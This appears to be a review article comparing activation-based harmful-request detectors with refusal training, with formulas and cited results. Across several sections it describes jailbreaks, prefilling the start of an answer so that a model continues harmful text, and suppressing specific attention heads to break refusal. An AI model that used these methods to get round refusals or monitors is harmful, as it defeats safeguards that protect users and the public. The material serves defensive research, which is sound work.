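# Detecting harmful requests from a model's activations versus training the model to refuse them: cost and robustness

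## What activations are and how the two defences work

A company that offers a large language model to the public has to decide how to handle requests for help with something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network or producing a toxic agent. It can train the model to refuse these requests, which is known as safety training. It can also leave the model unchanged and add a small detector, which flags a request when the numbers the model computes while processing it resemble those that harmful requests produce.

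### From text to activations

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, a vector, for each one. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 such layers. In every layer an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, a small neural network (the MLP) does further processing, and the layer adds both results to the vector it received. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, write this for a single token as

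h(l) = h(l−1) + Attn(l) + MLP(l)

where h(l) is the token's vector after layer l. These vectors are the model's activations, also called hidden states or internal representations. There is one for each token at each layer, so a request of 100 tokens leaves 8,000 of them in an 80-layer model, and each holds thousands of numbers. Because layers add to the vector and do not replace it, information from an early layer can persist through many later ones, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

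Attention lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In the question "How do I kill a Python process", the vector for "kill" cannot reflect the harmless words that follow it, but the vector for "process" can reflect the whole question. Many detectors therefore use the activations of the last token or combine those of all tokens. To write its answer, the model turns the final layer's vector into probabilities for the next token, appends a token and repeats. The answer therefore has activations too, so a detector can run on the request, the answer or both.

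A weighted sum multiplies each number in an activation vector by a fixed weight and adds the results. It can be used to read a property of the text if someone can find weights that make the total high when the property is present and low when it is absent. The linear representation hypothesis is that many high-level properties can be read this way. As *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) formulates it, a property corresponds, at least approximately, to a single direction in the space of activations, and the further a vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present.

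Finding such a direction can be very simple. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, separately averaged the activations of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, then used the difference between the two averages as the weights. The resulting direction does not necessarily represent harmfulness, because the weights will also reflect any vocabulary or phrasing that the harmful examples share.

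### How a probe reaches a decision

A probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations while the model itself stays unchanged. The basic kind, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, take as their starting point at the AI company Anthropic, is a weighted sum squeezed into the range from 0 to 1:

flag if sigmoid(w·h + b) > threshold

Here h is the activation vector, w holds the weights, b is a constant that shifts the total up or down, and sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A toy vector with three numbers shows the calculation. Let h = (2, −1, 0.5), w = (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and b = −0.3. Then

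w·h = 0.8 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1) + (−0.4) × 0.5 = 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.9

Adding b gives 0.6, and sigmoid(0.6) is about 0.65. The probe flags the request if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, because a score of 0.9 requires a sum of about 2.2.

Developers label a set of requests as harmful or harmless, run the model on them, store the activations, and fit w and b so that scores are near 1 for harmful requests and near 0 for harmless ones. They usually choose the threshold afterwards, on other data, based on which mistakes they most want to avoid. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, built probes at Google DeepMind to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. When they set the threshold, they weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. More elaborate probes differ mainly in how many layers they use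 and how they combine the scores of many tokens.

An activation detector consists of one or more probes with a threshold, running while the model is in use. The operator decides whether a flag blocks the conversation, substitutes a standard refusal or sends the case to a slower and more expensive check.

### What safety training changes, and where guard models fit

Safety training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how each layer computes its output. Developers show the model examples of good refusals, or reward it for answers that people or other models prefer. Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Context Injection*, describe the aim as raising the probability that the model refuses unsafe requests. The same weights produce both refusals and the model's other answers. Operators have no score or threshold to adjust, so making the model a little stricter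 or more lenient generally takes more training. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, name two characteristic errors of safety training: over-refusal, when the model turns down a harmless request, often one that resembles a harmful one, and under-refusal, when it answers a request it should have declined. Safety training can also reduce the model's general ability, a loss called the safety tax.

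Training a model to refuse also affects probes, because new weights produce new activations. Developers who retrain a model therefore have to check, and perhaps refit, any probe that runs on it. Chang and colleagues fit a separate probe for each model they study.

A third defence, the guard model, is a second language model that reads the text of the conversation and judges whether it is harmful, as Meta's Llama Guard does. Guard models and detectors both leave the protected model's weights unchanged, and surveys often call both "guardrails". But a guard model has to process the text from scratch, while a probe reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. Unlike a probe, a guard model doesn't need access to the protected model's internals, so it also works for someone who can only reach that model over the internet.

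McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than a language model that classifies text. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of using such a model. Both figures exclude the computation that produces the protected model's activations. Neither figure compares probes with safety training, and the savings apply only to operators who would otherwise run a language model as a classifier.

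### Attacks and error rates

A jailbreak is an input built to make a safety-trained model comply with a request it would normally refuse. A static attack uses jailbreaks from a fixed collection made without regard to the defence under test. In an adaptive attack, testers design or search for jailbreaks against that particular defence, usually by trying inputs and adjusting them based on the results. Cunningham and colleagues ran a static test of their probe alone, using about 7,000 exchanges that human testers had produced earlier. They then ran an adaptive test in which testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to get past the finished system, which included the probe.

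Whether an attack counts as adaptive depends on the defence, and published labels are not always a reliable guide. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of guardrails, used nine attack methods. Three used fixed prompts, three tailored their prompts to the protected model but ignored the guardrail, and three tailored their inputs to each guardrail. The second group is adaptive against the model's safety training but static against the guardrail, so a single benchmark can test one defence much harder than the other. Kramár and colleagues call one of their test sets "Adaptive Red Teaming", but its final version is static by the definition used here, because another model rewrites each harmful request only once, with no feedback on whether the result got through.

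The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that end in a harmful answer reaching the user. Researchers compute it in different ways, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the result depends on the method. Many papers count a harmful goal as achieved if any one of many tries succeeds. One published result that the paper re-examines used 392 tries, but was compared with a rival method that got only one. A request that gets a harmful answer on just 1% of tries has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

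Somebody or something also has to decide which answers are harmful, and that judge, usually another language model, makes mistakes. If the true success rate is α, the expected measured rate is

(share of harmful answers the judge recognises) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly condemns) × (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. Because the judge makes a different mix of errors on each system, the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This probably matters a good deal when comparing a detector with a safety-trained model. A detector's block produces a stock message that hardly any judge will misread, while a safety-trained model may produce hedged or partial answers that are much harder to score.

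A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags, and its miss rate, or false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests it lets through. Raising the threshold for flagging a request lowers the false positive rate but raises the miss rate. Because harmful requests are rare, even a small false positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags. If 100 requests in a million are harmful, a false positive rate of 0.1% produces about 1,000 false alarms, ten times the number of harmful requests.

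AUROC grades a detector without requiring a choice of threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. A detector with a fairly high AUROC can still make unusable decisions once a threshold is set. Schwarz tested probes for five models on 70 pairs of requests, each pair containing a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. The AUROCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.86. With thresholds set on easier data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also blocked between 69% and 99% of the harmless ones.

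That result involves a distribution shift, a difference between the data a defence was trained on and the data it meets in use. Prompt length alone can create such a shift. Kramár and colleagues trained a simple probe on short prompts, and it missed 14% of short attacks but 99% of attacks placed in very long prompts full of computer code. Safety training is also exposed to distribution shift, because the examples it uses may differ from the requests the model later receives.

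### What a fair comparison has to measure

Suppose a detector misses 40% of jailbreaks, and a safety-trained model without a detector has an attack success rate of 20%. It does not follow that the trained model is the better defence. A request that the detector misses still goes to a model, which may refuse it or give a useless answer. For a system with a detector,

attack success rate = miss rate × share of missed requests that get a harmful answer

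and the second factor depends on the model behind the detector.

Wang, Ji and colleagues' measurements show that a guard's miss rate can differ widely from the attack success rate. With no guardrail, their attacks succeeded against Llama-3-8B-Instruct 23.7% of the time on average. When Llama Guard screened the requests, it let 70.4% of the attacks through, yet only 22.7% succeeded. Nearly all the protection came from the model's own training, and the model would have refused most of what Llama Guard caught anyway. The two measures can also rank defences differently. GuardReasoner, a guard model that writes out its reasoning before a verdict, let through 28.0% of attacks when it screened requests and 14.1% when it screened answers. The attack success rates were 13.5% and 14.1%, so screening requests did slightly better despite missing twice as many attacks. These are guard models, but the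 same arithmetic applies to probes.

Missed attacks can also fail because the model cannot carry them out. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guardrails on simulated household robots. One guard model missed 40% of the malicious instructions, and the intended harm occurred in the simulator in 20% of cases. With text, disguising a request can make the model worse at answering it. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two such disguises to a set of difficult science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. Their tests therefore count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a grading list as the answer of a model without safeguards.

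A fair test therefore counts the harmful answers that reach the user. It should apply both defences to the same underlying model, use the same judge and the same number of tries for each, and have attackers put equal effort into defeating each one. It should also test the model with neither defence, to show how much each defence contributes.

A comparison of the two defences also has to hold the refusal rate on harmless requests equal, since any defence can stop every attack by refusing everything. When Cunningham and colleagues compare their probe with guard models, they set each threshold so that the classifier refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. A model trained to refuse has no threshold to set, so an experimenter would have to measure its over-refusal and then tune the detector to match. The choice of harmless requests also matters, because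 at the same WildChat rate the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the guard models did.

Equal compute is the hardest condition to establish. Safety training uses a lot of compute once, then adds little to each answer beyond generating the words of any refusal. A detector takes little compute to train but runs on every token for as long as the service lasts, and so does any guard model that checks its flags. Which defence uses more compute overall depends on how much traffic the model serves before its developers replace it, so a comparison at equal compute has to specify that volume.

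## The case for training the model to refuse

Supporters of safety training want the model to behave safely on its own, with no second system watching it. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise this position as safety by construction, meaning that developers make safety a goal of training so that the model's internal representations and decisions already reflect it. They object that when the training fails, no separate barrier remains to stop a dangerous action, which matters especially for the robots they study.

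An attacker can phrase a harmful request in endless ways, but the harmful answers form a smaller and better-defined set. Zou, Phan and colleagues therefore argue in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) that developers should remove the model's ability to produce those answers, instead of patching it against each new attack or filtering its inputs. If that worked completely, the wording of a request would no longer matter. The trained model needs no extra computation when it runs, and because the protection is in the weights, anyone who downloads an open model gets the refusals by default. They could leave out a separate detector, although fine-tuning can remove the refusals too.

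Training can also shape what the model writes in place of a harmful answer. With a detector, the operator can only block a request, pass it or escalate it, but many questions in biology or computer security call for a partial answer, because a general explanation is harmless and a detailed procedure is not. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example from OpenAI, in which o3, a model trained to refuse, was asked the same technical question about igniting a fireworks material in two wordings. It answered in full when the question read like an engineering exercise and refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious. GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to give the most useful answer that safety allows, responded to the first wording by withholding the specifications, explaining why, and pointing to professional standards and manufacturers'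 data sheets.

This is an advantage over detectors, but not over every method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers the model's activations during generation so that it gives explanations and safer alternatives instead of bare refusals.

### Fine-tuning on refusals

The simplest form of safety training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and adjust the weights to make those refusals more probable. They mix in harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model that saw only refusals would tend to refuse everything. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

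L = α × Σ ℓ(refusal | harmful request) + (1 − α) × Σ ℓ(helpful answer | harmless request)

Here ℓ is −log p, where p is the model's probability of giving the desired response. It is close to 0 when p is close to 1 and grows as p shrinks. The constant α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between harmful and harmless examples. When Xue and colleagues set α to 1, which removes the harmless examples, one model refused every harmless rewrite of the harmful requests it was trained on.

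### Training on preferences

Supervised fine-tuning shows the model only what it should write. Preference training also shows it what to avoid. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers applied to chat models in 2022, people compare pairs of answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs directly. For a request with one safe and one unsafe answer, the loss is

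−log σ( β × [ log(π(safe) / π_ref(safe)) − log(π(unsafe) / π_ref(unsafe)) ] )

where π is the probability under the model in training, π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference copy, σ is the sigmoid function and β controls how strongly training penalises departures from the reference. At the start the two copies are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the safe answer and halves that of the unsafe one, the bracket rises to 1.39. With β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

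DPO depends heavily on the labels in its preference pairs. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, used a language model to check two widely used collections of such pairs. In one, 82.2% of the preferred answers were unsafe, because "preferred" only meant the less harmful of two answers. In the other, 87.2% of the rejected answers were safe, because people had rejected them for being unhelpful. Running DPO on this data without cleaning it would often train the model toward unsafe answers or away from safe ones.

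Kumar and colleagues cleaned the data and then tested whether its order matters. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion weights whose refusals someone had already removed, so that any safety had to come from the new training. Each request came with a safe and an unsafe example answer, and they treated the pair as easy if the model's own answer was more similar to the safe one. They trained from easy to hard in three stages and replaced the reference copy after each. On three sets of harmful requests unlike the training data, models trained with ordinary DPO gave harmful answers 23.5% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the ordered version. Average attack success over five kinds of jailbreak fell from 37.4% to 20.9%. Both versions used the same training data and nearly the same number of training steps. Comparing a detector only with ordinary DPO may therefore understate what training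 can do, though about one in five attacks still succeeded against the ordered version.

### Reasoning over a written policy

A model trained on refusals or preference pairs has to infer the rules from examples. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024 and used for its reasoning models o1 and o3, the model learns to consult the rules themselves. According to Yuan and colleagues, developers first attach the written safety policy for the relevant topic to a request and instruct a reasoning model to consult it. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a second model, which also has the policy, discards examples with unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the requests and fine-tune on the remaining examples, so that the model learns to reason about the policy without being shown it. Finally, they train the model with reinforcement learning.

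Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, keeps this procedure but changes what counts as a good answer. In the fine-tuning stage the model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that gives reasons and alternatives. In the reinforcement learning stage it earns the reward

r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a full answer to a dangerous question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety. It earns nothing. A curt refusal might score 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1, and a refusal that explains the risk and suggests a safe alternative might score 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6. Because the reward is a product, the model does best by being as useful as it can without breaking the policy.

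Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer than the version trained to refuse on requests with unclear intent, and about as safe on openly malicious ones. Its safe replies to malicious requests were also more useful, by over one point on a four-point scale. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the other version more helpful in 30%. The safe-completion version's failures also tended to be less serious. These results are good evidence for the claim about graded answers, but they show little about determined attackers, because the prompts came from ordinary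 traffic rather than from people searching for weaknesses.

### Training on the activations themselves

The methods so far train on the model's text and don't directly control how its activations change. Two methods from 2024 use the activations directly, as a probe does, but to change the model's weights.

Latent adversarial training perturbs the activations. For each harmful request, the training program searches for a small change δ to the activations that makes the model most likely to comply, then adjusts the weights so that it refuses anyway:

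minimise over the weights, for the worst δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε: ℓ(refusal | harmful request, activations + δ)

The limit ε keeps the change small. Disguising a request changes the activations somewhat, so training against every small change may protect against disguises that nobody has written yet.

Zou and colleagues' circuit breakers reroute the activations. Developers keep a frozen copy of the original model and run it alongside the copy in training, on one set of harmful texts and one of harmless texts. The loss is

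L = c₁ × max(0, cos(h_orig, h_new)) + c₂ × ‖h_orig − h_new‖

The first term applies to the harmful texts. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this term pushes the new activations away from the direction that led to the harmful answer. The second term keeps the activations for the harmless texts where they were. Training begins with all the weight on the first term and ends with equal weight on both. If an attack gets the finished model to begin a harmful answer, the activations needed to continue it no longer arise. Over ten test settings, average attack success against Llama-3-8B fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, while the model's score on a test of chat quality fell only from 8.05 to 8.00. Schwinn (2024) soon reported in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that such figures may overstate the method's robustness.

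Zou and colleagues also compared training and detection almost directly. They trained two probes, a weighted sum and a small neural network, on the same two sets of text. They checked every token of the answer and substituted a refusal as soon as a probe flagged one. They chose thresholds so that each probe refused about as many WildChat conversations as the model with circuit breakers.

| | Original model | With weighted-sum probe | With neural-network probe | With circuit breakers |
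|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B: average attack success | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Mistral-7B: WildChat refusals | 2.0% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama-3-8B: average attack success | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |
| Llama-3-8B: WildChat refusals | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% | 6.2% |

On average, training did better than both probes for both models, but its margin over the better probe was modest. On Mistral-7B, the neural-network probe did better than training in two of the five test settings. The attacks did not take the probes into account, so an attacker who knew about them might have widened the gap. However, these refusal rates are many times the 0.1% at which Anthropic's researchers compared their classifiers, and the ranking could differ at that stricter setting.

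Circuit breakers also lack one of the advantages claimed for training, because they can make the model produce incoherent text where safe-completion training would produce a helpful partial answer. Zou and colleagues suggest adding a probe that detects when the circuit breakers have activated, so that the user gets a clear message.

### Which training choices matter

Comparing finished models gives some idea of what makes safety training work. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion weights. The tests used five collections of harmful requests, 56 jailbreak techniques and 4.6 million calls to the models. A guard model judged each response nine times, and the majority verdict counted.

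In most model families, the larger models were more vulnerable. The three safest models, two from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family and one from Alibaba's Qwen family, all reason before they answer. This does not prove that reasoning made them safe, because developers use different safety data and methods, which the study could not hold constant. In models that can answer with or without reasoning, reasoning had mixed effects on safety. On one benchmark, four such models produced unsafe content for 16.3% of prompts when they reasoned and 9.3% when they did not. Much of the difference came from the reasoning text, since 10.8% of the final answers were unsafe when the models reasoned.

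The evidence on later training is more direct because it compares the same model before and after that training. When developers trained existing models to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, the models generally became less safe. The success rate of one kind of attack on Llama-3.1-70B rose from 7.9% to 58.6%. Li and colleagues conclude that developers should treat safety as an explicit goal at every stage of training. If developers rely on safety training alone, improving an unrelated ability can unintentionally undo the protection.

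In *Beyond Routine Compliance*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) added training data that had almost nothing to do with safety. They collected 72,000 trick questions, mostly from posts on a Chinese internet forum, in which the obvious reading leads to a wrong answer. One example is whether skipping an exam is a good way to avoid failing it. A frozen copy of the model was given a hint about the trick. The copy in training was given only the question, generated its own answer, and was trained to match the frozen copy's probabilities for each token. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 safety examples without jailbreaks, half of them harmful requests and half harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

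Adding the trick questions to safety fine-tuning lowered the attack success rate for all three models on all three collections of disguised harmful requests, by 12 percentage points on average. For Qwen3-8B, the rate on one collection fell from 65% to 41%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.8 to 2 points.

The models' written reasoning suggests why the trick questions helped. Models trained with and without them worked out what a disguised request was asking for about equally often, but those trained with them applied a safety rule before harmful planning began in about 15 percentage points more cases. Many failures of the ordinary safety-trained models therefore seem to come from not acting on a danger rather than from misunderstanding the request. However, Wang, Xu and colleagues ran each version only once, and they did not try the same training method on 72,000 ordinary questions,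 so some of the gain may come from the method rather than the trick questions. When they combined the trick questions with a stronger safety-training procedure, the average gain shrank to 2.4 points.

Developers can also start shaping a model's behaviour during pretraining. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch and varied only the texts about AI. When about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents in which AI systems behave well, the share of harmful choices in multiple-choice scenarios fell from 45% to 9%. After identical safety training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, that model still made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the baseline model. The scenarios tested whether an AI would deceive people or seek power for itself, not whether it would help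 a user do harm, so the result is only indirect evidence about refusals. It does suggest that safety training may not erase tendencies learned in pretraining. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) similarly attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, meaning the model before safety training.

### Refusal in the first few words

The best-known objection to safety training is that it changes little more than how an answer begins. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Gemma-7B began 96.7% with "I am unable".

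Much of a model's refusal behavior depends on the first few words of its answer. Qi and colleagues took the base versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, which had no safety training, and forced their answers to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2 and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. In ordinary text, people who open with an apology and a refusal rarely go on to do what they were asked, and a base model has already learned that pattern. Safety training can therefore make a model refuse nearly all harmful requests just by making those opening words more likely.

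To see whether it had done so, the researchers compared each chat model with its base version at every position in a harmful answer. They used KL divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another. The two versions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. In the extreme case, the probability of a harmful answer splits into two factors:

P(whole answer) = P(first token) × P(rest, given the first token)

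The probability of a harmful answer is the probability that the model starts one multiplied by the probability that it continues once started. Training can reduce the first probability to 0 while leaving the second at 1, and the model then looks perfectly safe until something gets it past the first token. When Qi and colleagues began the answer with five tokens of a harmful one, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully 42.1% of the time, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens.

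The usual training methods do little to prevent this. People who write example refusals do not start with part of a harmful answer and then switch to refusing. In reinforcement learning, the model earns rewards only on answers it produces itself, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never begins a harmful answer that training could correct.

This explanation may not apply to every model. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap*, warn that accounts in which safety training changes a model's output without fully changing its internal representations are still hypotheses about particular models. But models released since 2024 still have the weakness. Li and colleagues found that interfering with the opening of an answer worked far better than adding similar text to the request, across the open models they tested and in some commercial ones. GPT-5.2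 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed their behaviour, though outsiders cannot tell how much of that resistance comes from training and how much from other safeguards. Companies that host a model can also reduce the risk by not letting users write the start of its answer, but they lose that control once the weights are public.

### Training beyond the opening

If shallow refusal comes from gaps in the training data, developers can fill them. Qi and colleagues built 256 recovery examples, each with a harmful request, the start of a harmful answer and then a refusal. The text is unnatural, but it shows the model how to turn back. The loss has the same form as for ordinary fine-tuning on refusals:

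α × ℓ(refusal | harmful request, first k tokens of a harmful answer) + (1 − α) × ℓ(original answer | harmless request)

Half the time k was 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. With α = 0.2, four fifths of the weight went to preserving the model's answers to harmless requests.

Training on recovery examples largely stopped Llama-2-7B-Chat from continuing harmful answers that had been started for it. The model continued only 2.8% of the time when given five tokens of such an answer, and 4.5% when given 40. The training also roughly halved the success rate of an attack it had not imitated, an automated search for text that breaks the model's refusals, from 36.5% to 18.4% of the same requests. On a test of general usefulness, the model's win rate against an older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

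The same training also worked on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, in *SafeThinker* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Attacks on the opening of the answer succeeded between 68.5% and 81.5% of the time before this training, depending on their length, and 0.6% of the time after it. The study also tried a small classifier on the activations of the unmodified model. It recognised openly harmful requests but mistook many of the altered openings for harmless text, so here the trained model resisted attacks that the classifier missed. However, the classifier was trained on harmful and harmless instructions, and one trained on partly written answers might do better.

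Kumar and colleagues' easy-to-hard ordering also reached further into the answer, without using recovery examples. They measured how much training had lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, the average reduction was 3.3 with ordinary DPO and 9.0 with the ordered version. The success rate of attacks on the opening also fell, from 60.0% to 23.5% on Qwen3-8B. Recovery training achieved much lower rates in the other two studies, although they tested different models.

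*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) uses a model's activations to enable refusal even deep into an answer. Partway through the answer, the method inserts the tokens that normally introduce an assistant's turn and reads the activations there. The further a harmful answer has progressed, the more clearly those activations distinguish it from a harmless one. The activations can therefore clearly indicate that an answer is harmful even when the model keeps writing it.

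## The case for reading the model's activations at runtime

An operator can act directly on a model's activations when they indicate that an answer is harmful but the model keeps writing. A model trained to refuse has to recognise a harmful request and then decline it, whereas a detector only has to recognise it because ordinary software does the blocking. Supporters of detectors consider recognition the more reliable step. The trick-question experiment by Wang, Xu and colleagues supports this view, since many of the failures came after the model had understood the disguised request.

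Kramár and colleagues focus on monitoring the model in use because they consider current methods of training it to reject harmful requests too fragile. Such training might be enough if it worked reliably.

### Reusing the model's own work

A guard model cheap enough to run on every conversation is usually much less capable than the model it protects. An attacker can exploit this gap by disguising a request so that the stronger model can decode it but the guard can't. A probe is less vulnerable to this attack because it reads the activations of the protected model itself, which must work out what the request means to give a useful answer. Kramár and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Youstra and colleagues that found probes to be a stronger defence than language models against requests written in cipher. However, the activations may represent the meaning in a form that a weighted sum can't pick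 out.

A system can also reuse the model's computation without a probe. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude responds, the system adds a short instruction to assess the conversation. The system has kept the earlier computation, so Claude doesn't have to process the conversation again. Claude writes only a few tokens, which give the kind of harm, a priority for human review and a one-sentence explanation. On Claude Fable 5, at a false positive rate of 1%, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

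A self-assessment gives reviewers an explanation, which a probe's score does not. But it comes after the response, so it is better suited to detecting misuse than to blocking an answer in progress. It also depends on what the model writes, so a jailbreak that changes the model's answers might change its assessments too.

### Leaving the served model unchanged

A detector can't cause a safety tax, because it doesn't change the model's weights. It also lets a company offer the same model under different rules. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, according to their *System Card* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these safeguards for customers Anthropic has vetted. If the restrictions were in the weights, Anthropic would have to train a second model or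 teach one model to tell customers apart. Anthropic kept this arrangement in November and credits the safeguards with allowing it to offer Fable to all users (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Operators can also correct a detector without retraining the model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about ordinary health. When a classifier flagged a question, the system handed it to a less capable model. Anthropic then rewrote the rules for what the classifier should flag, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut the number of biology questions handed over by about 85% in the company's tests. It does not state whether the classifier reads activations or text, but the advantage applies to any detector separate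 from the model. The episode also shows that a detector can be as overcautious as a model trained to refuse.

### What remains readable during a jailbreak

Detectors are most useful if signs of harm persist in the activations when refusal fails. Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for such signs in attention heads. Each layer has several heads that work in parallel (32 in Llama-3-8B), and each head gathers information from earlier tokens in its own way.

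The researchers first calculated a refusal direction. Like Schwarz's, it was the difference between two average activations, in this case at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. The clearest direction came from layer 12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and layer 14 in Llama-2-7B-Chat. They then worked backwards through the weights to calculate how much each attention head in the earlier layers contributed to that direction.

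They needed pairs consisting of a plain harmful request that the model refused and a disguised version that it answered. Out of about 10,000 attack attempts, only 176 pairs qualified for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2. For each head, they compared its contributions on two kinds of request with an overlap score:

overlap = ∫ min(p₁(x), p₂(x)) dx

Here p₁ and p₂ are the distributions of the head's contribution for the two kinds of request. The overlap is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. A head counted as responding to harm if its overlap between harmful and harmless requests was below 0.5.

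In Llama-3, 118 of the 416 heads examined responded to harm. During successful jailbreaks, 80 behaved much as they did on plain requests, 21 contributed less to the refusal direction, and 17 contributed more. Most of the weakened heads were in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones were mainly in layers 5 to 12. Llama-2 showed a similar pattern. The jailbreaks therefore seem to interfere with some early heads, while many later ones still respond to the harm.

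Yin and colleagues found support for this account when they suppressed eight of the weakened heads in Llama-3. The model then complied with 95% of the harmful requests it normally refused, whereas suppressing 21 heads chosen at random raised compliance to only 4%. Suppressing a few of these heads is enough to break refusal, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

Jailbreaks weaken the signal in the middle layers, where the average strength of the heads' contributions was 28% lower than on plain harmful requests in Llama-3 and 44% lower in Llama-2. Suppressing the strengthened heads reduced the remaining signal by only 14% and 18%, respectively, so most of it must come from elsewhere.

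It is also unclear what the strengthened heads detect. When the researchers divided each head's contribution among the prompt's tokens, the strengthened heads responded most to the words that disguised the harmful request, not to the request itself, so they may partly be recognising the style of a jailbreak. If so, a detector that relies on them could flag harmless requests in that style and miss jailbreaks in a new one.

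### A detector built on the persistent signal

Yin and colleagues turned this finding into a detector that needs no gradient training. It measures the contribution of each part of the model to the refusal direction at the end of the request, then standardises it:

z = (contribution − average on harmless requests) / standard deviation on harmless requests

The detector keeps only the parts that separate harmful from harmless requests with an overlap below 0.3, and averages the m highest values of z. The detector flags the request if this average exceeds a threshold. The method still requires labelled examples to select the parts, m and the threshold for each model.

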